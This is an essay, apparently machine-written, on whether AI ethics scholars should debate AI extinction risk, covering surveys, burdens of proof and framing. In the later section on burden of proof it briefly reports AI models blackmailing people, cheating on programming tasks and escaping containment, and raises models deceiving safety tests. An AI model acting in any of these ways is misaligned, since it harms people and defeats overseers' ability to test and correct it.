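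A review of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that people can safely dismiss a clever argument they don't understand largely because they trust that the relevant experts have found something wrong with it. If many historians testified on television that George Washington was not the first US president, a viewer would no longer know that he was. Fantl agrees, but the reviewer objects that a viewer who knew the historians were about to speak could keep her knowledge by changing the channel, which the reviewer calls "ostrich epistemology".

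A critic who relies on Fantl therefore needs most competent people to have rejected the extinction argument, and most haven't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

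Most of the people whom Grace and colleagues invited to take the survey did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Respondents were also judging from the AI systems of 2023, which could do far less than those of 2026. Ethics scholars can fairly object that building neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on the future of humanity. These are reasons to give the survey less weight, but they don't make it evidence that competent people consider the risk negligible.

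Less formal figures deserve more suspicion. The table in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* originally gave Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to correct it, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

The worried researchers include Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement of May 2023. They have been among the field's leading figures, so they aren't outsiders seeking respectability from it. The list of signatories can't show how common the worry is among researchers, because it includes only people who chose to sign.

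The sceptics also disagree among themselves. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, LeCun said that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements were missing, and that people would keep it docile. His partner, Melanie Mitchell, thought it was not possible that soon. Both may still be right that the risk is tiny, but the question is hardly settled when they disagree about which premises of the extinction argument are false.

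*Not up for debate* discusses a useful standard, by which an issue is settled when empirical evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. Evolution is settled by this standard, but extinction risk is not settled in either direction. The standard therefore doesn't justify scholars in refusing to debate the risk, or safety researchers in treating sceptics as deniers.

Many critics would answer that they never claimed to know the extinction argument is false, only that the evidence for it is thin, as Bender and Hanna say. That position is reasonable and may be correct. But Levy and Fantl defend refusal only by people who know that a view is false, and somebody can think a claim is badly supported without knowing that it is false. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises dismissive responses to AI risk from the standpoint of risk management, where people routinely prepare for things they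 don't expect to happen. A hotel owner who has seen no evidence of a fire still has to discuss the fire escapes. To dismiss extinction as a topic, a critic would have to know that its probability is extremely low, not just that nobody has shown it to be high.

People are also poor judges of what they know about politically charged questions. Peters and Nottelmann cite an experiment by Kahan and colleagues with 1,111 participants, in which those good at mathematics were 45 percent more likely to solve a problem when the right answer suited their political beliefs. Peters and Nottelmann conclude that academics may overestimate how clearly false an opponent's view is. Their conclusion applies equally to safety researchers who think the ethicists have no arguments.

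Governments have also taken up the question. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and Senator Sanders has since hosted a panel on it. This political interest limits what a refusal to debate can achieve, though it isn't evidence that the danger is real. One scholar can't withhold legitimacy that governments have already granted. If she objects to their granting it, she has a reason to attend, since the meetings will take place with or without her.

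### Whether rebuttal makes up for the signal

Experiments on science denial offer some evidence about what happens when the critic does not take part in a debate. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported six online experiments in which a total of 1,773 participants read or listened to a science denier. The denier argued against vaccination in five of the experiments and against action on climate change in the other.

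In one version, the denier says that nobody should expect people to take a vaccine that is less than 100 percent safe. Some participants then heard an advocate for science reply with facts, such as the vaccine's safety record. Others heard him expose the denier's technique by pointing out that science can't guarantee complete safety for any medical product, including aspirin. A third group heard both replies, and a fourth heard no advocate. Schmid and Betsch measured people's attitudes and intentions before and after, and expressed the effects in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

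| Comparison | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| After the debate, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Advocate present, compared with absent | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Reply with facts, compared with no such reply | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Reply exposing the technique, compared with no such reply | +0.31 | +0.31 |

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered him. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage, and combining them worked no better than using either alone. Schmid and Betsch also looked for signs that rebuttal backfires, for example among US conservatives or people with little confidence in vaccines, and found none.

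This counts against the legitimation argument. If the advocate's presence made the denier look more credible, the comparison between debates with and without an advocate already includes that harm, and the rebuttal more than made up for it. But in five of the six experiments, the debate usually still did some harm overall even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore accept that refusing is better if it would cause the organiser to cancel the event. A scholar deciding whether to decline should ask whether the event would go ahead without her. Schmid and Betsch also accept that an advocate may have to stay away when the format isn't serious or her safety is at risk.

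All the participants in Schmid and Betsch's experiments heard the denier speak, but Gould and Dawkins were also worried about people who skip the debate and learn only that a famous scientist agreed to one. Schmid and Betsch also measured effects straight after the discussion, so their results don't show whether the benefit of a rebuttal lasts longer than the memory of two experts on a stage.

The experimenters also knew from the start which speaker was right. In a debate about extinction, each side would treat the other as the denier. These results offer some encouragement to a scholar who is right about the risk, but they won't help her find out whether she is right. She would also have fewer established facts to reply with than an expert on vaccines has.

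The Munk Debate is an obvious real case because the organisers polled the audience before and after. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Before the debate, 67 percent agreed and 33 percent disagreed, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The first figures published afterwards were 61 to 39, which the organisers later corrected to 64 to 36. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won.

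One vote like this shows very little. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and nobody has said how many people replied. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 320 of the supporters and 180 of the opponents answered the email, the result would be 64% to 36%. The whole shift could therefore come from opponents being slightly more willing to reply.

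Even a perfect count would not test whether debate lends legitimacy, because there was no comparison group that missed the debate and two thirds of the audience already believed in the threat. The audience also voted on whether the threat exists, not on whether it deserves a hearing. A critic can conclude from the vote only that two sceptics accepted an invitation and that there is no sign that it hurt their cause. A safety researcher who treats the small loss as proof that debates favour glib opponents also reads too much into the vote.

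### What refusal costs

Scholars who refuse to debate because of the harm it does should also weigh the harm of refusing. Peters and Nottelmann identify three harms of no-platforming: fewer encounters with sincere opponents, weaker scrutiny of what academics take for granted, and more public distrust of universities. They are writing about universities that exclude speakers, but these harms also arise in part when scholars exclude themselves.

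Some of the evidence about sincere opponents comes from an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, in which 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation to give an accident victim. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued for a higher sum than the others wanted. Some groups knew that this person was playing devil's advocate, while others thought the dissent was genuine. The arguments were identical, but people who thought the dissent was genuine came up with more thoughts on both sides of the question. This is one small study, but it suggests that safety researchers lose something if they only meet ethicists' objections in summaries by other safety researchers. The ethicists lose something too, because opponents can show them which of their objections already have an answer.

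Levy describes how this loss of public trust happens. People who hear that a university has excluded a speaker for political reasons have some reason, even if a misleading one, to doubt what the university says on related topics. A scholar who declines one debate will damage trust far less than a university with a policy of exclusion. But when many ethicists seem to be declining, onlookers may suspect, fairly or not, that they lack arguments.

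Peters and Nottelmann call the result an "epistemic dilemma" because there are good reasons on both sides and nobody has yet shown which weigh more in any disputed case. They set aside some speakers, including people who break the law by speaking, talk only meaningless jargon or set out to win by manipulation. They also count typical Holocaust deniers among the people a university can uncontroversially exclude, so their criticism doesn't apply to Lipstadt's refusal. Refusing to debate Bengio is a disputed case, so the scholar has to weigh the reasons.

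The harm a debate does may depend partly on its format and audience. Peters and Nottelmann say that a crank can take over a lecture more easily than a classroom discussion with an expert. They add that a small boost in credibility before a huge audience may do more harm than a big boost before a small one. By that measure, a scholar who fears lending legitimacy should worry much more about a television special than a university seminar.

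Fantl has a different worry, about people who debate with no intention of changing their minds. If they hide this, he thinks, they are manipulating the other person, and if they admit it, they sound condescending and persuade nobody. The philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick disagrees, arguing in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl’s The Limitations of the Open Mind* that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful without objectionable deception. Fantl's worry is serious in a private conversation with a friend who has fallen for a conspiracy theory. It matters much less on a stage, where everyone knows the speakers have come to defend a side and hope to win over the audience. Fantl himself allows that convincing an audience can be a good reason to engage closed-mindedly.

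### Attention to present harms

A critic might accept all this and still refuse to debate, on the grounds that debates divert people's attention even if they don't change their beliefs. Melanie Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate that taking extinction seriously draws attention away from the real, short-term risks. *Nature* made the same complaint in its 2023 editorial, contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks.

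*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes one version of this claim as a causal chain in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from the harms AI is causing now. Each link is open to doubt. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may well have caused the worry about extinction too. More investment need not reduce concern about present harms, and companies have shown plenty of concern about those that might damage their brands. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

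The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim directly in a 2025 paper, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. In all the groups, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

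The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one fear simply pushes out the other in a reader's mind. But a parliamentary committee with two days for hearings has to divide its time between topics in a way that someone reading a headline doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

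The evidence about institutions is mixed. At the British summit, only one of the four round tables about risks was devoted to matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. But the Ford Foundation, which had given DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, gave it $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, soon after the two open letters. Neither fact settles much, because nobody knows what the summit's agenda or the foundation's grants would have been without the letters.

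The distraction argument also assumes that the risk is small. An hour spent on extinction is wasted if the probability is one in a billion but may be well spent if it is 5 percent, so a critic who relies on this argument still has to address the probability. Refusing may not save attention either. If the event goes ahead without the critic, the audience will still spend the evening on extinction, with no one on stage to change the subject the way Whittaker did on her panel with Tegmark.

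## Testing the claim that critics carry an unfair burden

A critic who agrees to debate AI extinction risk first has to find out what the other side thinks. Critics who haven't done so are usually defended on the grounds that the reading never ends and that it isn't their job to disprove a danger nobody has demonstrated. These are separate complaints. The first is about the reading burden, the time a critic must spend on the other side's texts before her criticism counts as informed. The second is about the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence or lose the argument. A critic can have the first burden without the second, just as a defence lawyer may have to read ten thousand pages of a fraud case even though the prosecution has to prove the fraud.

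### How AI safety publishes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied AI safety much as sociologists study laboratories, in a paper published in *First Monday* in 2024. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. In the paper's opening example, a student reads a book about superintelligence, joins a forum, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings reading forum research on how to make her employer's models safer.

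In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained why outsiders find this literature hard to follow. People post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the matter is urgent. She also listed books that newcomers tend to have read, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

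Ahmed and her colleagues think understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims, according to *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Princeton University's announcement of an early talk about the research. That seems right for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as forecasts. It is less true of an argument with five premises, which readers can check without knowing who funded it.

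In *AGI Ruin*, a well-known forum post from 2022, Yudkowsky tells readers "you need a different introduction than this one" if they don't know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are, or don't see for themselves why they are true. He was writing for people already in the field, and a physicist might say the same to someone who has never heard of momentum. But he also turns away a reader who understands both ideas and thinks one of them is false. If safety researchers treat disagreement as a sign that someone hasn't read enough, no amount of reading will qualify her to disagree.

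### The case for peer review

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks academics have a good reason not to read much of this work. In a June 2023 essay about effective altruism, he explains that a journal editor usually sends a manuscript to at least two anonymous specialists, who can recommend rejection or insist on changes. Anyone can comment on a forum post, but only after it appears, so no reviewer can block it. When a foundation commissions reviews of its own reports, the authors usually learn who the reviewers are, which gives the reviewers a reason to be gentle. Thorstad says most academics therefore expect such work to be poor and ignore it.

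Peer review lets a few people check work for everyone else. Without it, each critic has to sort good posts from bad ones, unpaid, before she can start to disagree with any of them. This burden is real, and safety researchers who skip journals shift it to their readers.

Thorstad's evidence that peer review works is mixed. He cites a survey in which 93 percent of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, but their careers depend on the system. He also cites a study of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which those with better review scores produced more papers and citations. Another study, of four leading economics journals, found that papers referees liked more were later cited more. These studies are better evidence than the survey, though people also cite papers that are wrong. Thorstad's own essay didn't go through peer review, and he admits that a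 typical blog post takes him about four hours, compared with four months for a paper.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives several reasons why safety researchers avoid journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often bad. So many overworked academics use ChatGPT to write their reviews that a major conference condemned the practice on its ethics page.

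David Krueger, whom Bender and Hanna mocked on their podcast, collected less flattering reasons in 2023. Safety researchers outside universities told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. People who write only for their own colleagues can't fairly blame outsiders for failing to keep up. They also miss things themselves. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers studying the insides of AI models keep reinventing methods that already exist. (The publication gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, so it has no obvious motive to run the field down.)

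Thorstad's argument is a good reason to read reviewed work first. It is a poor reason to ignore the extinction argument in 2026, because reviewed versions of it are now available:

- Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a shorter version of his report, appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited.
- The philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the main arguments in the journal *Philosophy Compass* in 2024.
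- Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann presented a version based on current training methods at a leading machine-learning conference, also in 2024.
- Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty others made a shorter case, aimed at policymakers, in *Science*, the same year.

Peer reviewers check whether a paper seems sound but seldom repeat the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals. None supported its central claim by citing an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the system. He classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such evidence could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations properly. Critics can reasonably complain that few outsiders have tested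 the field's experimental claims, but they can no longer say that the argument for extinction risk exists only in blog posts.

### Which version a critic has to answer

Even critics who know the literature have trouble deciding which argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that they want to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". The three run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a financial interest in people believing that fast AI development is safe.

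A reader brought this up in the comments under a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett replied that he had been publicly sceptical of the extinction argument since at least 2023, well before he thought of starting an AI company. He may still be biased, but he has clearly done the reading, so his complaint carries more weight than it would from someone who hadn't.

Barnett and colleagues chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case, but they struggled to extract an argument from it. In the chapter on why AI systems would have the wrong goals, they counted a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented AI company.

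Some of their readers replied, reasonably, that critics can read several texts and answer the best version of the argument, as academics routinely do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems trained with current methods will end up with alien preferences. Many other safety researchers think that much smaller differences from human preferences would be dangerous in a system powerful enough to get its way. So a critic who shows that AI systems have fairly human preferences has answered Yudkowsky and Soares, but perhaps not Carlsmith.

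But answering the best version is harder than it sounds because, as another reader pointed out, a critic who repairs an argument may end up with a view its supporters would reject. She would then have done the work of repairing their argument, only to be told that she had missed the point. This could easily happen in AI safety, where people who agree that the danger is serious differ widely about its source. Some worry about the language models that companies sell now, while others worry about designs nobody has built yet.

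In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), the Canadian logician Ralph Johnson divides an argument into an illative core, which consists of the reasons and the conclusion, and a dialectical tier, where the arguer deals with objections and rival views. Johnson thinks an argument without the dialectical tier is unfinished, because someone who knows of a serious objection can't rationally accept the conclusion until the arguer has dealt with it.

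The philosopher Trudy Govier objected that this duty would never end, because every answer to an objection is itself an argument, which would need answers to its own objections. Johnson later limited the duty largely to standard objections, the ones that come up repeatedly when people discuss the issue.

By this rule, a critic who argues that AI can't cause extinction has to address instrumental convergence, because most versions of the argument for extinction risk rely on it. She doesn't have to answer an obscure forum post, even a clever one. Safety researchers have to explain why people couldn't just switch the AI off, even when the question is asked rudely. A scholar who makes no argument about extinction has no objections to answer, but Bender and Hanna do make such an argument when they call the evidence for doomers' scenarios "thin".

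Under Johnson's rule, critics should address the most common version of an argument, which may not be the best one. That seems fair in a public debate, because safety researchers who have a better version can publish it somewhere prominent and make it the standard one. Someone who wants to find out whether AI is likely to kill everyone should still look for the best version, but for her own sake and not because she owes it to an opponent.

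### A day's reading

A plausible minimum reading list for critics would be the three articles from 2024, Carlsmith's full report, *AGI Ruin* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The table shows how long they would take to read at 240 words a minute, close to the average the psychologist Marc Brysbaert found for adults silently reading English non-fiction. The word counts are estimates for the main text, based partly on page counts, and could be off by a fifth or more.

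| Text | Words (estimate) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | 3,000 | 13 minutes |
| Bales and colleagues, 2024 | 8,000 | 33 minutes |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2024 | 8,000 | 33 minutes |
| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | 9,000 | 38 minutes |
| Carlsmith's report, 2021 | 30,000 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | 55,000 | 3 hours 49 minutes |
| Total | 113,000 | 7 hours 51 minutes |

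That is one working day, or two for a careful reader who takes notes. The three books on Ahmed's list would add about 300,000 words, or another 21 hours. Yudkowsky's collected essays on rationality, through which many safety researchers found the field, run to more than half a million words, or about 35 hours. A critic who felt obliged to read all of this would spend over 60 hours before starting to write, and new forum posts would have appeared by then.

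A day of reading is not much to ask of a scholar who wants to publish a rebuttal, since she would spend longer on the background to an article in her own field. It is a lot to ask before ten minutes on the radio, but the three articles take about 80 minutes and would be decent preparation for that. The reading burden is therefore a better excuse for turning down an event than for never finding out what the argument is. It also doesn't excuse a critic from reading the literature before she says what it lacks, such as strong evidence.

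Safety researchers who want to answer their critics have a similar task, because much of the critics' case is scattered across interviews, opinion pieces and social media. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and six colleagues could name few scholarly versions of it, one of them a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They therefore assembled the critics' arguments themselves and declined to attribute the result to anyone in particular. They may have refuted something that no critic believes, and critics run the same risk when they argue against AI safety.

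One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so their finding is worth checking against other sources. Ethics researchers have published plenty of reviewed work that touches on the subject. Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, for example, came out in *First Monday*, as Ahmed's study did, but it covers where the extinction worry comes from and doesn't address the premises. Bender and her colleagues also answer worried readers with a list of things to read. If that is a fair thing to expect, safety researchers can expect them to do some reading too.

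### Unpaid work

Critics might object more to who has to put in the hours than to how many it takes. In 2016 the philosopher Nora Berenstain introduced the term "epistemic exploitation" for what happens when privileged people make marginalised people educate them about oppression. She describes this work as unpaid, mostly unrecognised and emotionally draining. It also puts the person being asked in a double bind. The questioner may take a refusal to mean that she is hostile or has nothing to say, but if she agrees, he can doubt each of her answers, and someone else will later ask the same questions.

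Some demands on ethics researchers fit this description. If an interviewer asks Gebru, who is Black, to prove yet again that facial recognition can be worse at recognising Black women, he is asking her to justify concern about an injustice to people like her. Asking her whether instrumental convergence is a sound idea is different, because that is a question about computer science, her own profession, and it would be just as reasonable to ask LeCun. The work isn't always unpaid either. The forum post *Bounty available* offered ethicists money for their arguments. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk, though FTX collapsed within two months.

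The double bind does carry over to the extinction debate. A critic who declines to take part may look as if she has no argument, and if she accepts, she often works unpaid against people who study the subject for a living. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", while the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to DAIR was $1.1 million. Most of Coefficient's money pays for research rather than for arguing with ethicists, but it still lets one side produce far more writing than the other has the paid time to read. A funder who sincerely wants good criticism could pay critics for the time they spend reading that work.

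### "How do you know?"

In the podcast *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked Gebru how people had come to expect a godlike superintelligence. She said she keeps telling the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". When reporters ask how she knows, she answers, "I'm not the person you should be asking that question." She presumably means that reporters should ask the people who say such machines are coming.

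In a dispute over fact, the person who makes a claim normally has to support it, partly because people can invent claims faster than anyone can refute them. For example, nobody has to disprove the existence of the china teapot that Bertrand Russell imagined orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect.

But Gebru's remark can mean two things. If she means that no superintelligence exists today, safety researchers agree with her and nobody has to prove anything. If she means that nobody will ever build one, she is making a prediction, and the reporters are right to ask her to support it. She could avoid that burden by saying only that nobody has shown that one is coming. Those who say it is coming would then have to prove it, but her message would reassure the public less.

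The rest of her answer to Duran is mostly about motives. She describes a "coded message" in which technology billionaires promise utopia if they control AI and apocalypse if somebody else does. She also recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. This was a factual claim about what AI could do, so he owed her a reason, and in her account he doesn't give one.

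Disputes over risk often follow a different rule, under which whoever creates the risk has to show that it is acceptable. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show regulators that it is safe enough, rather than patients having to show that it will harm them. The company makes the profit while the patients take the risk, and it knows more about the drug than they do. Some mistakes also can't be undone, and extinction is the clearest example.

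Navaie applies this rule to AI. He calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric and precautionary" and wants researchers to examine every claim of safety as though it were false. He compares AI with commercial aviation, where engineers design for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. He grants that AI lacks the accident statistics to make such a figure meaningful, but he keeps the principle that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence of safety should be.

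The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 1,000. Someone who is 99 percent sure that there will be no disaster should still pay, because a 1 percent chance is ten times that threshold. In a dispute over fact, most people would consider 99 percent confidence enough to settle the question.

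The arithmetic gives unreasonable results when the damage is unlimited. If extinction is bad enough, even a one in a trillion chance of it will justify almost any precaution, and anyone could stop a project by imagining a way for it to cause extinction. The rule for risk should therefore first require people who raise an alarm to describe a plausible way for the harm to happen and offer some evidence that it could. Once they have done so, whoever is creating the danger should have to show that it is acceptably small. Courts similarly require a plaintiff to make a basic case before the defendant has to answer it.

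Much of the dispute about extinction is over whether those raising the alarm have met that requirement. Barnett and colleagues think they haven't. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about today's systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples from existing models, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these kinds of misbehaviour are rare and recognisably human, and so are not evidence of alien drives. That objection counts against the book, but a model that blackmails people from human motives is still dangerous. Barnett and colleagues also wrote before the 2026 reports of OpenAI models escaping containment.

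Some safety researchers reject the demand for present evidence. They argue that the most worrying behaviour would appear only in systems more capable than today's, so people have to rely partly on reasoning. This is possible, but it is also convenient for anyone whose predictions haven't come true. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting AI without such evidence to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. He might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect because companies train their models to seem friendly, and nobody trained the co-worker. But it does show a weakness in the demand that developers prove their systems safe.

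Navaie's argument has the same weakness when he writes that an AI system's apparent success in a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. If passing and failing a test are both evidence of danger, no developer can meet the burden, and running the test is pointless. Safety researchers could avoid this by saying beforehand which results would reassure them. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can guarantee safety, and asks only for a research record that outsiders can inspect and challenge.

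If the alarm has met the requirement, the burden falls on the companies building the systems, not on Gebru. A safety researcher who tells her to prove that AI is safe is applying the rule to the wrong person. Her answer to the reporters is therefore good enough under either rule, provided she is only declining to believe in machine gods. It would not be good enough if she urged a legislature to reject a safety law because machine gods don't exist. She would then be asking other people to accept a risk, and they could fairly ask how she knows. Company executives have the least reason to complain about the burden. Those who say their own products might kill everyone owe an explanation both for making the claim and for creating the danger.

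Both camps use whichever rule about the burden of proof suits them. Ethics researchers usually ask for proof of extinction risk, but put the burden on the maker when a product is already in use. The *Stochastic Parrots* reply to the pause letter said that companies should bear the onus of making their systems safe. In October 2026, Gebru complained in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

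Safety researchers want developers to prove that future systems will be safe, but when critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, Swoboda and his colleagues object that there is no evidence for this. Barnett and colleagues ask the doomers for evidence, but their own confidence that developers will fix problems as they appear is also a prediction. They support it with the history of OpenAI's models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is relevant evidence, but none of those models was powerful enough to resist correction, so it doesn't show what would happen with one that was.

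Switching rules this way can be consistent. Police have arrested innocent people because of faulty facial recognition, so anyone warning about it can cite cases. A critic could apply the same entry requirement to every danger and conclude that facial recognition meets it and superintelligence doesn't. But to reach that conclusion honestly, she would have to do at least some of the reading on the evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

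## Testing the claim that rebuttal grants the framing

A critic who knows the literature may still object to the question, because arguing about whether AI will kill everyone seems to grant that "AI" is a single thing, that it could act on its own and that the subject is worth discussing. She could win the argument and still leave the audience believing all three. Philosophers of language have explained how assumptions spread in this way, and their account supports part of her objection.

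### How assumptions get into a conversation

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without stating it. You can find one by making the sentence negative or turning it into a question, then checking what the speaker still takes for granted. Someone who says "Her brother has stopped smoking", "Her brother hasn't stopped smoking" or "Has her brother stopped smoking?" takes for granted that she has a brother who used to smoke.

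The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) why hearers usually go along with this. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, where each play changes the score and the score affects which plays are allowed next. Part of the score in a conversation is what philosophers call the common ground, meaning whatever the participants treat as agreed. An assumption gets into it in four steps:

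1. Someone says or asks something that makes sense only if the assumption holds.
2. The hearers work out, usually without noticing, that the speaker needs it.
3. They could object, but that would interrupt the conversation, so they let it pass.
4. The assumption joins the common ground, and later speakers build on it.

One of Lewis's examples is a remark that "even George" could win. A hearer who knows nothing about George will take him for a weak candidate, unless somebody asks what the speaker means by "even". The philosopher Rae Langton calls this kind of objection blocking, in *Blocking as Counter-Speech* (2018). Someone who instead replies "No, he'll lose" contradicts the speaker but lets the insult to George stand. Langton is mostly interested in speech that degrades people, which often works because the degrading part is left unsaid. Blocking forces the speaker to defend that part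 or drop it.

A critic who only says "No, AI won't kill us" is in the same position as the person who says George will lose. She needs to know which assumptions she is leaving unchallenged and whether they matter.

### "What is your probability of doom?"

People in AI safety hear this question so often that they shorten the answer to "p(doom)". Whoever asks it takes several things for granted:

- "Doom" means one outcome, and both people have the same one in mind. In practice some mean extinction and others a permanent loss of control.
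- The person answering has a probability, or could come up with one that means something.
- A number is informative without a date or any reasons.
- The outcome is something to forecast, like rain, and doesn't depend much on what people decide to build or forbid.

The fourth is more a suggestion than a strict presupposition, since people also forecast elections in which they plan to vote. But it is probably the one that bothers ethics researchers most.

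Answering "About 2 percent" accepts the whole list. An answer that blocks it might be: "It depends on what you mean by doom and what companies are allowed to do. If you mean an AI system killing everyone in the next ten years, I think it's very unlikely, because the system would have to keep running while thousands of people tried to shut it down. I can't give an honest number, because there are no past cases to count. I'd start by making hospitals test these systems before they buy them."

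Without the second sentence of that answer, the interviewer would learn that the critic dislikes the question but not whether she expects AI to kill her.

The question leaves open the main point in dispute, which is whether doom is likely or even possible, because "zero" is an acceptable answer. A critic who thinks that any answer concedes the danger has misread the question.

People who like the question can also make it more precise. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Hubinger specifies an outcome and a date, but he still treats his personal number as informative. A sceptic could challenge that by asking what he would expect to see differently if the true figure were 1 percent.

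### The schism, the coin and criti-hype

Bender gave a good example of blocking in July 2023, after two journalists asked her about the "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), she points out that a schism is a split in something that used to be whole, so the word implies that the two were once a single field. She had already raised this objection with both journalists when they spoke, and she wrote the post to make it public.

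The two fields did begin separately, which supports Bender's position, but that doesn't show whether the extinction argument is sound. Her own wording also contains an assumption that her opponents would need to challenge. In the opening that OODA Loop reproduced, she contrasts fears "inspired by fantasies" with "actual harms". A safety researcher who replied only that his concerns were more urgent than hers would have left the word "fantasies" unchallenged.

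*The AI Con* makes a broader complaint, in a passage that Bender and colleagues quote in their newsletter. It calls boosters, who want AI built as fast as possible, and doomers "two sides of the same coin". According to the book, both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices.

That description is only partly accurate. Most people who fear extinction do expect AI to become autonomous and powerful, and many hope for great benefits if it goes well. But those who campaign for an international ban on superintelligence clearly don't think it is inevitable, since they are trying to prevent it. People who share a belief may also both be right. A company that sells nuclear reactors and a protester who wants them closed agree that a reactor core holds a dangerous amount of energy,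 and the protester doesn't promote reactors by saying so.

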